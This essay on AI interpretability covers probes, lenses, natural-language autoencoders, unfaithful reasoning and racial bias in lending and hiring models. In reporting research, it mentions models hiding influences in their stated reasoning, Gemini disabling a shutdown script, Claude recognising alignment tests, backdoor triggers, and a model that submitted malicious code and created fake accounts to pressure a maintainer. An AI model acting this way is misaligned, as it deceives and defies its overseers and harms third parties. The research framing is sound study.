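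Suppose a lender's neural network reads two years of an applicant's bank transactions, and an engineer wants to know whether it represents "unstable income". No input variable has that name. The engineer asks loan officers to label several thousand past applicants as having stable or unstable income, runs the files through the network, and saves the activations $h$ at one layer. A linear probe then learns to predict the labels from these activations:

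$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ contains one learned weight per activation, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the applicant's income is unstable. The engineer measures the probe's accuracy on applicants it wasn't trained on. If the accuracy is high, the layer contains information about income stability that can be extracted with a weighted sum of its activations.

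*R-lens: Making J-lens More Faithful on Early Layers* (2026) describes linear probes that use a language model's activations to distinguish between ten famous athletes with at least 99% accuracy, and uses them to find how early in the network this becomes possible.

A high score can still mislead, because the transactions contain information about income and some of it would remain even in a network with random weights. The engineer should therefore run the same probe on such a network for comparison. A probe also can't find a concept that nobody has labeled.

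### Zebras and stripes

A probe shows that a network represents a concept, but not whether the concept affects the output. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues at Google proposed concept activation vectors to estimate that effect. Their best-known example tests whether stripes matter when a network classifies a photograph as "zebra".

The researcher collects photographs of striped things and of random things, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets, pointing towards the striped side. For a photograph $x$, the sensitivity of the zebra logit $z$ to stripes is

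$$S(x) = \nabla_h z\bigl(h(x)\bigr) \cdot v = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{z\bigl(h(x) + \epsilon v\bigr) - z\bigl(h(x)\bigr)}{\epsilon}$$

The sensitivity is how fast the logit rises as the activations move towards "striped". Suppose the layer has only two activations, the gradient is (2, −1), and $v$ is (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, so moving the activations 0.1 units towards "striped" would raise the logit by about 0.1. The researcher repeats this for many zebra photographs and reports the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity. If 90 out of 100 are positive, the score is 0.9, regardless of how large the effects are.

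Any set of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues also computed scores for sets of random photographs and rejected a concept if its scores didn't reliably differ from those. This check doesn't catch badly chosen examples. If most of the lender's examples of unstable income came from young applicants, the vector would partly represent youth, and a high score could mean that the network was sensitive to age. The sensitivity is also a gradient, so it can miss the effect of a larger change, as the gradient shortcut for circuits can.

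### Making the decision pass through the concepts

Concept bottleneck models are built to predict from concepts that people chose, so there is no need to ask whether the network uses them. The first part of the model estimates a score for each concept, and the second part makes its prediction from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested the design in 2020 on knee X-rays and photographs of birds, with concepts such as bone spurs and wing colour, and reported accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks.

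Suppose the lender builds such a model with two concepts, unstable income ($u$) and heavy debt ($d$), each scored from 0 to 1. The second part calculates the risk of default, in per cent, as

$$\text{risk} = 5 + 20u + 15d$$

and the lender refuses anyone above 15%. A freelance translator gets $u = 0.9$ and $d = 0.2$, so the risk is 26% and the lender refuses. The refusal letter can give "unstable income" as the main reason. The translator replies that the irregular deposits are instalments from one client on a fixed three-year contract. A loan officer agrees, sets $u$ to 0, and runs the second part again. The risk falls to 8%, and the lender approves.

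With an ordinary network, the officer could accept the translator's argument but would have no way to enter it. Here the correction changes the prediction through the same calculation that produced the refusal. But this works only if each score measures the concept it is labeled with, and training can undermine that.

When engineers train both parts together to predict defaults, the first part can improve the predictions by slipping other information into the concept scores. This is called leakage. Suppose gambling payments help to predict default, but "gambling" isn't on the list. Two applicants have equally steady incomes and the same debt score of 0.4, but one of them gambles:

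| Applicant | Unstable income | Heavy debt | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't gamble | 0.05 | 0.4 | 12% | Approve |
| Gambles | 0.25 | 0.4 | 16% | Refuse |

An officer would read both income scores as "stable" because they are well below 0.5. But the difference between them, which is unrelated to income, decides the second case. A letter giving unstable income as the reason would be false, even though the lender built the model specifically to give true reasons.

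Training the two parts separately removes the incentive to encode extra information in the scores, but scores between 0 and 1 can still carry some. The lender could round each score to 0 or 1, but the model would then give both applicants a risk of 5%, making it less accurate if gamblers default more often. Adding "gambling" to the list would restore the accuracy and give the applicant an honest reason. But somebody has to think of the missing concept and label examples of it, and the lender may not want to admit that it looks at gambling.

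### Reading an activation as a list of words

Language models offer another source of labels, because they already have a vocabulary. The model gets its final logits by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies this step to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

The norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The lens takes a single activation vector and returns a ranked list of tokens. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) surveys a family of such lenses and loosely defines their output as "somewhat human-interpretable, maybe causally relevant".

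The logit lens assumes that middle layers store information in the same format as the last one. A simple residual stream might hold two numbers, which the final layer reads as the scores for "banana" and "spider", in that order. If a middle layer stores them in reverse order and later layers swap them, an activation of (3, 0.5) there means "spider", but the logit lens gives "banana".

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first measure how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ changes the final layer, both at the same position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

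$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ would be the matrix that swaps the numbers, so the lens would give "spider". If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The averaging matters because a matrix computed from a single prompt would mix what an activation generally inclines the model to say with how the model uses it in that prompt.

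Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the step more reliably than the logit lens on all six. Its advantage was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. On one question that requires identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as it moved through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" before finding "Mars" and "red" in the later layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens list in that order.

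They also tried the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer to match the model's final output. Of the three lenses, it predicted the output best and the J-lens did worst. But on the Mars question, the tuned lens gave "red" from early on and mostly skipped "Mars". A lens can therefore predict the answer well while showing little of how the model reached it.

The J-lens gives mostly noise in about the first third of the network. *R-lens* reduces this noise by calculating the gradients differently, so that fewer errors build up on the way back through the layers. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens found it at layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest models tested. The J-lens may not suit small models either, since *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that it did worse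 than the logit lens on that model. Gurnee and colleagues had studied mainly large models and didn't know whether their findings would hold for small ones.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a further revision, the J++ lens. The J-lens averages over all token positions equally, including some with very noisy gradients. The J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer, calculates a separate $J_\ell$ for each group, and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor results. It also adopts the R-lens's gradients and filters out meaningless tokens. Its input and output are unchanged, and it still needs only one matrix per layer. In Anthropic's tests it found intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though the team presents the result as preliminary.

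All these lenses output lists, which limits their use for explanation. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without showing how the model relates them. If a language model assessed a loan application and a lens gave "high", "debt" and "income", a reader couldn't tell whether the debt or the income was high.

### Training a model to describe activations

A sentence can express relations that a list can't, so some researchers train language models to describe activations in sentences. In LatentQA, developed by Pan and colleagues, a model receives an activation and a question about it, then outputs an answer. The training data comes from conversations in which an opening instruction determines the answer. For example, if the instruction is to talk about quantum mechanics, the model learns to answer "by presenting paradoxes about quantum mechanics" when asked how the assistant engages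 the user.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models on Pan and colleagues' data and found that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about 10% either way. The models also confidently made things up. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one invented a reason involving memorable brand names. These models had only a basic form of the training, so better ones may be more reliable. But a question always hints at possible answers, and a model can guess from the hint instead of reading the activation.

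A natural language autoencoder works without questions. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert h - \text{reconstruction}(z) \bigr\rVert^2$$

The idea is that a description must contain much of what the activation encodes if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation every time and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of text written by Claude, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Training on the reconstruction error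 then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score measures how much of the activation can be recovered from its description, not whether the description is true. It doesn't require readable text either. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalisers began producing gibberish while their scores rose. The finished versions don't seem to rely on a hidden code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. But their descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. For instance, a description of an activation from a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions.

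Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were more often right about the general theme than about specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several tokens. They therefore use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, even before the message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. Researchers would have been unlikely to ask a question-answering model whether Claude took this user for a Russian speaker.

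Each description requires generating about 500 tokens, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. A J-lens, by contrast, needs one matrix multiplication per layer.

### Information that is present but not used

Lists and descriptions have the same weakness as probes. "Spanish" can appear at the top of a lens's list even if the model isn't using the fact that the text is Spanish.

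Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 various tasks involving passages in Spanish and other languages. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever the task. Each token has its own direction in the lens, so they then measured how far the activation extended along the "Spanish" and "French" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If the two directions were at right angles, an activation with 4 units of "Spanish" and 1 of "French" would end up with 1 unit of "Spanish" and 4 of "French".

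| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

The model used this representation of "Spanish" to name the language or to infer something from it, but not to keep writing Spanish. It must have used other information about the language for that. Someone who looked only at the lens's list couldn't have told these cases apart.

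A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Claude continued a passage whose lines were roughly equal in width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

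Swaps can also test the steps in a chain of reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and the lens shows "spider". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such prompts, swapping the intermediate step produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model probably worked out the animal first, because swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This timing makes it less likely that the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8".

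The same team showed that a successful probe can reveal little about whether a model uses the information it finds. For 90 two-step questions, they built a probe direction for the unspoken step without using the J-lens. They then split this direction into two parts. A few J-lens directions could reproduce the first part, which made up about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they also stopped the remainder from altering the J-lens part later in the network, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. The model therefore made little use of most of the information the probe had found about the concept when reaching its answer.

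Researchers can test written descriptions in a similar way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Claude's planned rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They added the difference to Claude's activation at the line break, and Claude changed its rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, they told Claude in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit didn't include the answers it produced. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up.

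A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Swapping number words in the J-lens often had little effect, which could mean that the model handles small numbers elsewhere or that the lens has the wrong direction for them. Similarly, if pushing along the "unstable income" direction doesn't change a credit score, an engineer can't yet tell a regulator that the network ignores income stability.

### Concepts without human names

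All these methods translate a network's states into words people already have, but some patterns the network learned may not match any human concept. It is unclear how often this happens, partly because researchers can also fail to name a pattern for other reasons.

Some concepts have names too long for the J-lens to show whole. "Prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses such concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues propose their own extension. Other patterns have no common name but are easy to describe, such as the number of characters since the last line break.

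The more radical claim is that some patterns can't be put into words at all. Gurnee and colleagues report that they couldn't make sense of the lens's top words at some positions. They don't know whether these words were noise, reflected a concept without a one-token name, or had real content that they failed to recognise. The claim calls for caution because the R-lens found sensible words in early layers where the J-lens had given gibberish, so some of what looked untranslatable was due to a fault in the J-lens.

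The words the J-lens can supply cover only a small part of what goes on inside the model. A few lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Much of the rest seems to concern syntax and bookkeeping, which a linguist could still describe. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* distinguishes the space the lens defines from the model's actual "cognitive space", which the lens space is only meant to approximate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might be unable to put some of its own information into words. For example, a model with a hidden backdoor might not be able to describe the trigger, even though other techniques could detect it. A verbaliser would then fail, but a person who found the trigger might still describe it easily.

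A lender can still explain why it refused a loan if its model uses a few familiar input variables, because the refusal letter can cite those variables without describing anything inside the network. The lenses and verbalisers wouldn't help with such a model, because they depend on a language model's ability to produce words.

The difficulty arises when the reason for a refusal is a pattern across thousands of bank transactions or pages of free text. The lender will be tempted to describe the pattern with the nearest familiar concept. Suppose the pattern matches what loan officers call unstable income for 90 of 100 refused applicants. If the lender gave all 100 that reason, the other ten would receive a plausible but false explanation, like the musician whose letter cited "insufficient projected income".

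A counterfactual could sometimes describe the pattern even if there is no word for it. The lender might be able to tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their rent had left the account after their salary arrived instead of before. The applicant could check that and act on it. If the smallest change that would have reversed the decision involved 200 unrelated transactions, however, the applicant could not act on the counterfactual, even though it would be true.

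The lender could then switch to a concept bottleneck model and accept some loss of accuracy, or keep the network and give applicants an approximate reason. US and EU law both require a true account of the decision, so an approximate reason will rarely be enough. A lender may therefore have to stop refusing credit based on a pattern it can't explain in words an applicant would understand.

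## Explaining a decision made by a language model

A lender that gives the whole application to a language model still has this problem, even though the model will give a reason whenever someone asks for one. Suppose the model reads an application and writes "Refuse", with two sentences about a gap in the applicant's employment. Those sentences are one possible explanation. Another would list the parts of the application that changed the answer, which might include the applicant's name. A third would describe the computation that produced the token "Refuse". The way these models work does not guarantee that the three explanations agree.

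If the model writes "Refuse" before its reasons, the text of the reasons can't have caused the refusal. If it writes the reasons first, they become part of the input from which it computes the decision, and they can change it.

Even then, they can mislead. Suppose researchers take two applications that differ only in the name, save the reasons the model writes for each, and then swap the reasons (the figures are invented):

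| Name on the application | Reasons in the text | Chance of "Refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Connor | Written for Connor | 20% |
| Connor | Written for Lakesha | 50% |
| Lakesha | Written for Connor | 30% |
| Lakesha | Written for Lakesha | 60% |

When the model writes its own reasons, changing the name from Connor to Lakesha raises the chance of refusal from 20% to 60%. Of these 40 percentage points, 30 come through the reasons, because the model mentions the employment gap for Lakesha but not the same gap for Connor. The other 10 come directly from the name. A letter that cited the gap would be accurate, since the gap is real and writing about it did make refusal more likely, but it would omit that the name led the model to mention the gap.

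### Planted hints

Nobody has a full list of what influences a model's answer, so researchers plant an influence of their own and check whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed the answer, and a faithful account should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which applies this test to 12 models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, defines the faithfulness rate as

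$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{answers the hint changed, where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers the hint changed}}$$

Suppose researchers add hints to 1,000 questions, the model switches its answer on 200, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those. The disclosure rate is then 25%. The other 800 answers don't count because the hint didn't change them, so there was no influence to disclose. A model that samples its answers will also sometimes switch by chance. If 20 of the 200 switches happened by chance, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in none of those 20, the true rate would be 50/180, or 28%.

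In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that on some tasks the final answer rarely changed. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models that had not been trained to reason at length before answering.

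Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with that training in 2025. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers placed the hint inside the model's own reasoning by inserting plausible or extreme reasons. This reliably changed the output, although DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted the plausible reasons. Models almost never mentioned the extreme reasons afterwards. Qwen3-235B disclosed them 17.9% of the time, but disclosed the plausible ones far more often.

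This result should worry a lender more than the quiz results do. The inserted text demonstrably affected the output, and the models were least likely to mention it when it was hardest to defend. If a model refused an applicant for a reason that no lender could print, it might well give a different reason when asked to explain.

Hints are still an artificial test. They are conspicuous sentences added on purpose, whereas a real application contains a name, an address and a school, any of which might affect the model's decision. A high score on planted hints wouldn't show that a model discloses when those details affect its decision.

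### Résumés that differ only in a name

Economists have long tested employers by sending them pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran the same test on language models that screened job candidates. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, this instruction seemed to work. The four open models they tested invited Black and White candidates to interview at rates within 2 percentage points of each other.

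The gap grew when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Their gaps disappeared when they were told to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

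All these gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones, and similar but mostly smaller gaps favoured women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but removing it made little difference. The direction of such gaps differs between models, so it can't be assumed in advance.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had training in extended reasoning. Changing the candidate's apparent race or gender had reversed its decision on 63 résumés, but they found no acknowledgment of this in its reasoning for any of them.

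For each of those 63 candidates, the swap explains the decision in a way the model's own reasons don't, by showing that another name would have changed it. Some of the reversals may have happened by chance, but chance doesn't easily explain a gap of 10 or 11 points across all the résumés. The swap also takes little effort and needs no access to the model's internals, so a regulator could run it on a commercial model.

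Karvonen and Marks suggest that the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning may depend on the task. A model needs its written steps to work through a long calculation, so those steps are more likely to reflect how it got the answer. But it can screen a résumé without written reasoning and still produce a plausible justification. If they are right, lending and hiring are among the decisions for which a model's stated reasons are least reliable.

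### Finding race inside the model

Telling a model not to discriminate can make it more biased. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, to decide whether to admit fictional university applicants. Each profile gave grades, clubs, recommendation letters and a name that suggested the applicant's race. Gemma admitted 62% of White applicants and just under 50% of Black applicants. Adding an instruction not to discriminate made Gemma more biased and lowered its admission rate by 25 percentage points. When the instruction was worded more firmly, Gemma rejected nearly everyone.

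Nguyen and Tan therefore looked for the place where Gemma represented race. They took a target applicant and a source applicant, and replaced part of the target's activation $H$ with the source's:

$$H' = P^{\perp} H(\text{target}) + P\,H(\text{source})$$

$P$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along a chosen set of directions, called a subspace, and $P^{\perp}$ keeps everything else. Software adjusted the subspace so that the swap would produce, as often as possible, the decision Gemma would have made if only the name had changed. Swaps using the best subspace, at the last token of the prompt in layer 10, produced that decision in 85% of tests, while guessing would be right about half the time.

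To reduce the bias, they replaced every applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. They then tried a subspace learned from the admissions task on three other versions of the problem. Their bias score measures how much the decision on the same qualifications varies across the four races, from 0 (no variation) to 50:

| Gemma's task | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
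|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, before | 58% | 50% | 52% | 62% | 13.5 |
| Admissions, after | 60% | 63% | 62% | 58% | 5.8 |
| Hiring, before | 67% | 61% | 64% | 71% | 7.3 |
| Hiring, after | 69% | 70% | 70% | 71% | 2.7 |
| Admissions as a bulleted list, before | 42% | 37% | 40% | 44% | 9.5 |
| Admissions as a bulleted list, after | 1% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 3.1 |
| Admissions with race stated, before | 68% | 57% | 71% | 19% | 22.3 |
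| Admissions with race stated, after | 73% | 76% | 78% | 69% | 4.8 |

The fix carried over from admissions to hiring, but it failed when the same profile came as a bulleted list. The bias score still fell in that case, because Gemma now rejected almost everybody and so treated applicants almost equally.

In the last pair of rows, the method seems to have worked, but averaging the entire activation, without trying to single out race, worked about as well. These rows also show that Gemma admitted only 19% of applicants whose profile said they were White, even though it favoured applicants with White-sounding names. On LLaMA, the method reduced the bias in admissions by about a third but didn't work for hiring, and it carried over to other prompts even less well.

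Karvonen and Marks had more success with a simpler edit. For each layer, they averaged the activations for the two groups and took the direction $u$ from one average to the other, after some rescaling. They then moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ along that direction:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose prompts with White-sounding names average 4 along the race direction and prompts with Black-sounding names average 2. The intervention changes every applicant's value, such as 3.8, to the midpoint of 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender at every token and layer.

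They found the directions with short invented scenarios and tested the edit on real résumés, with different companies and instructions. After the edit, the gaps in interview rates were always below 2.5 points and usually below 1. Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. Setting the direction to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

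It isn't clear why one fix generalized so much better than the other. The models in Karvonen and Marks's study were 6 to 13 times as large as Gemma 2B, and larger models may represent race more consistently. The size of the edit probably matters too. Nguyen and Tan's subspace had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, and they optimized it to reverse decisions, so it may have captured much besides race that affects the decision. An edit of that size can also do a lot of damage, since removing 500 random dimensions made Gemma reject everyone.

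### What changing the names couldn't show

A résumé can reveal a candidate's race even without a name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either historically Black colleges (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White ones (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Swapping the colleges shows that the college affected the models' decisions, but it can't separate the effect of race from that of prestige or region, which a college also suggests.

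The internal edit can show, at least partly, how the college influenced the decision. Karvonen and Marks found their race direction without using any colleges, yet neutralising it removed most of the gap. The college must therefore have influenced the decision largely through something the model also derives from names. That might include more than race, but it is unlikely to be the reputation of Howard's computing courses.

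Changing names can also miss a difference inside the model. In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income and loan, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. They made Gemma-3 12B choose between a token for approval and one for denial, and used the gap between the two logits to measure how strongly it favored either choice. Changing the name affected neither the decisions nor the gap.

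Inside the network, however, the average activations for the two groups moved further apart through nearly all the layers. Tripathy and Buckmann took the average difference at a layer, $\mu$, and added it to individual applications:

$$h' = h + d\,\alpha\,\mu$$

Setting $d = 1$ moves the activation towards the average for Black-associated names, $d = -1$ moves it the other way, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In sensitive middle layers, steering with $d = 1$ turned nearly all approvals for applicants with White-associated names into denials, while approvals for applicants with Black-associated names mostly survived steering with $d = -1$. One would expect this if the model links the $d = 1$ direction with denial, because the opposite push would only make an approval firmer. Qwen2.5 14B showed the reverse pattern.

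These reversals are easy to overinterpret because the edits were so strong. At $\alpha = 1$, the edit would move an application by the average difference between the groups, which is roughly what changing the name does. Tripathy and Buckmann tried edits 5 to 40 times as strong. The experiment shows that the model holds information about race in a form that could change its decisions, although it didn't do so on the prompts they tested.

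Other prompts might produce different results. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model repeatedly reword the instructions, and it found wordings that made Gemma discriminate against applicants with Black-associated names, even though they included no instruction to do so. They could also make the bias consistent by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, an ordinary careers page was enough to produce a bias. A lender that has passed a name test with one prompt should therefore repeat the test whenever the prompt changes.

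Two other studies examine the internal representations that connect a candidate's name to the model's decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies directions that represent how expert a model takes someone to be, and finds that pushing along them changes hiring rates. Demographic groups can differ along these directions even when tests of the model's behaviour find no bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) finds that training models to be helpful and harmless moved their internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired. It moved those of race and gender the opposite way, in line with the models' preference for female and Black candidates. A developer could use such a finding to decide which stage of training to change, whereas a name test on the finished model wouldn't identify the stage.

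These studies identify a direction that affects the decision and show what happens when it changes. This is enough for a repair, but none of the studies traces a decision step by step. Tripathy and Buckmann tried to decompose the difference between the groups into sparse autoencoder features, but failed. A fuller account would need something like Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs, tracing the decision from the applicant's name to "Refuse".

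A refused applicant gains less from the internal experiments than a lender does. If changing the name reverses the refusal, the applicant already knows that the name affected the decision. If the refusal stands, learning that the model represents race in its middle layers doesn't help the applicant much. An internal edit could help an applicant directly, though, because the model may also infer race from other clues, such as a college or a postcode. The lender could neutralise the race direction and run the same file again. A changed decision would suggest that race had counted, whichever clue the model used, provided that the edit didn't disturb anything else.

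### From whole networks to single actions

Laboratories have also begun to ask more often why a model did one particular thing. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the team had given up that goal in favour of problems whose solution would make advanced AI safer, with a way to measure progress on each.

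Part of the reason was that the team was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 working on. It had judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations, and had improved that accuracy without learning whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Nanda and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

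They also recommend trying the simplest method first, and in one of their cases they didn't examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. A drive for self-preservation could have explained this. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they added a sentence giving the shutdown absolute priority, the model complied every time.

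This is consistent with the evidence that written reasons are unreliable, because the researchers used the reasoning only to form a hypothesis, which they then tested by changing the prompt. Karvonen and Marks's name swaps are the same kind of test, but they had to come up with the right hypothesis themselves because the written reasoning would never have suggested it.

Simple methods don't always work. In Nanda and colleagues' main example of useful interpretability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly shown no misbehaviour on a set of alignment tests. The model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from its activations a direction that represented this recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that much of what they now propose isn't mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense, and say the name doesn't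 matter.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey gives the growing number of incidents as one reason for it. In July, for instance, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm, but AISI and Anthropic investigated why the model had made it.

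Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on finding out "what contextual factors drove its decisions". These factors correspond to the debts and missed payments in a loan file. An investigator wants to know which instruction, message or search result led the agent to act, and whether it would have acted differently if that input had been different. The audience is also wider, because Lindsey counts explaining the causes to the public as part of the work. An engineer may need to look inside the network to find the answer, but the answer has to explain the decision.

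The other motive is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Besides the evidence from Anthropic's own models, Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on monitors that read activations directly, to catch misbehaviour that a model never puts into words.

### The case for seeking complete mechanisms

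Neither laboratory claims that the ambitious programme is worthless. Barez and colleagues list both it and the pragmatic programme among six current approaches to the field. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may lead to the biggest discoveries, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they expect too many researchers to choose it anyway, because most researchers enjoy it.

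In a reply to their post, a reader objected to planning research around its expected impact. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had kept to projects likely to have an impact within ten years. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the forgotten people whose curiosity led nowhere, but the reader is right to warn against expecting every useful discovery to be planned.

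*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes how pragmatists evaluate research. Studying a model's internals takes more work than rewording a prompt, but pragmatists judge it by whether it beats such simple methods on a given task. Research selected this way may not teach anyone how the model works. The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, whose descriptions can be false and can't be traced to particular parts of the activation. This is a real danger, although pragmatists can choose a task that tests understanding. Nanda and colleagues suggest one in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it.

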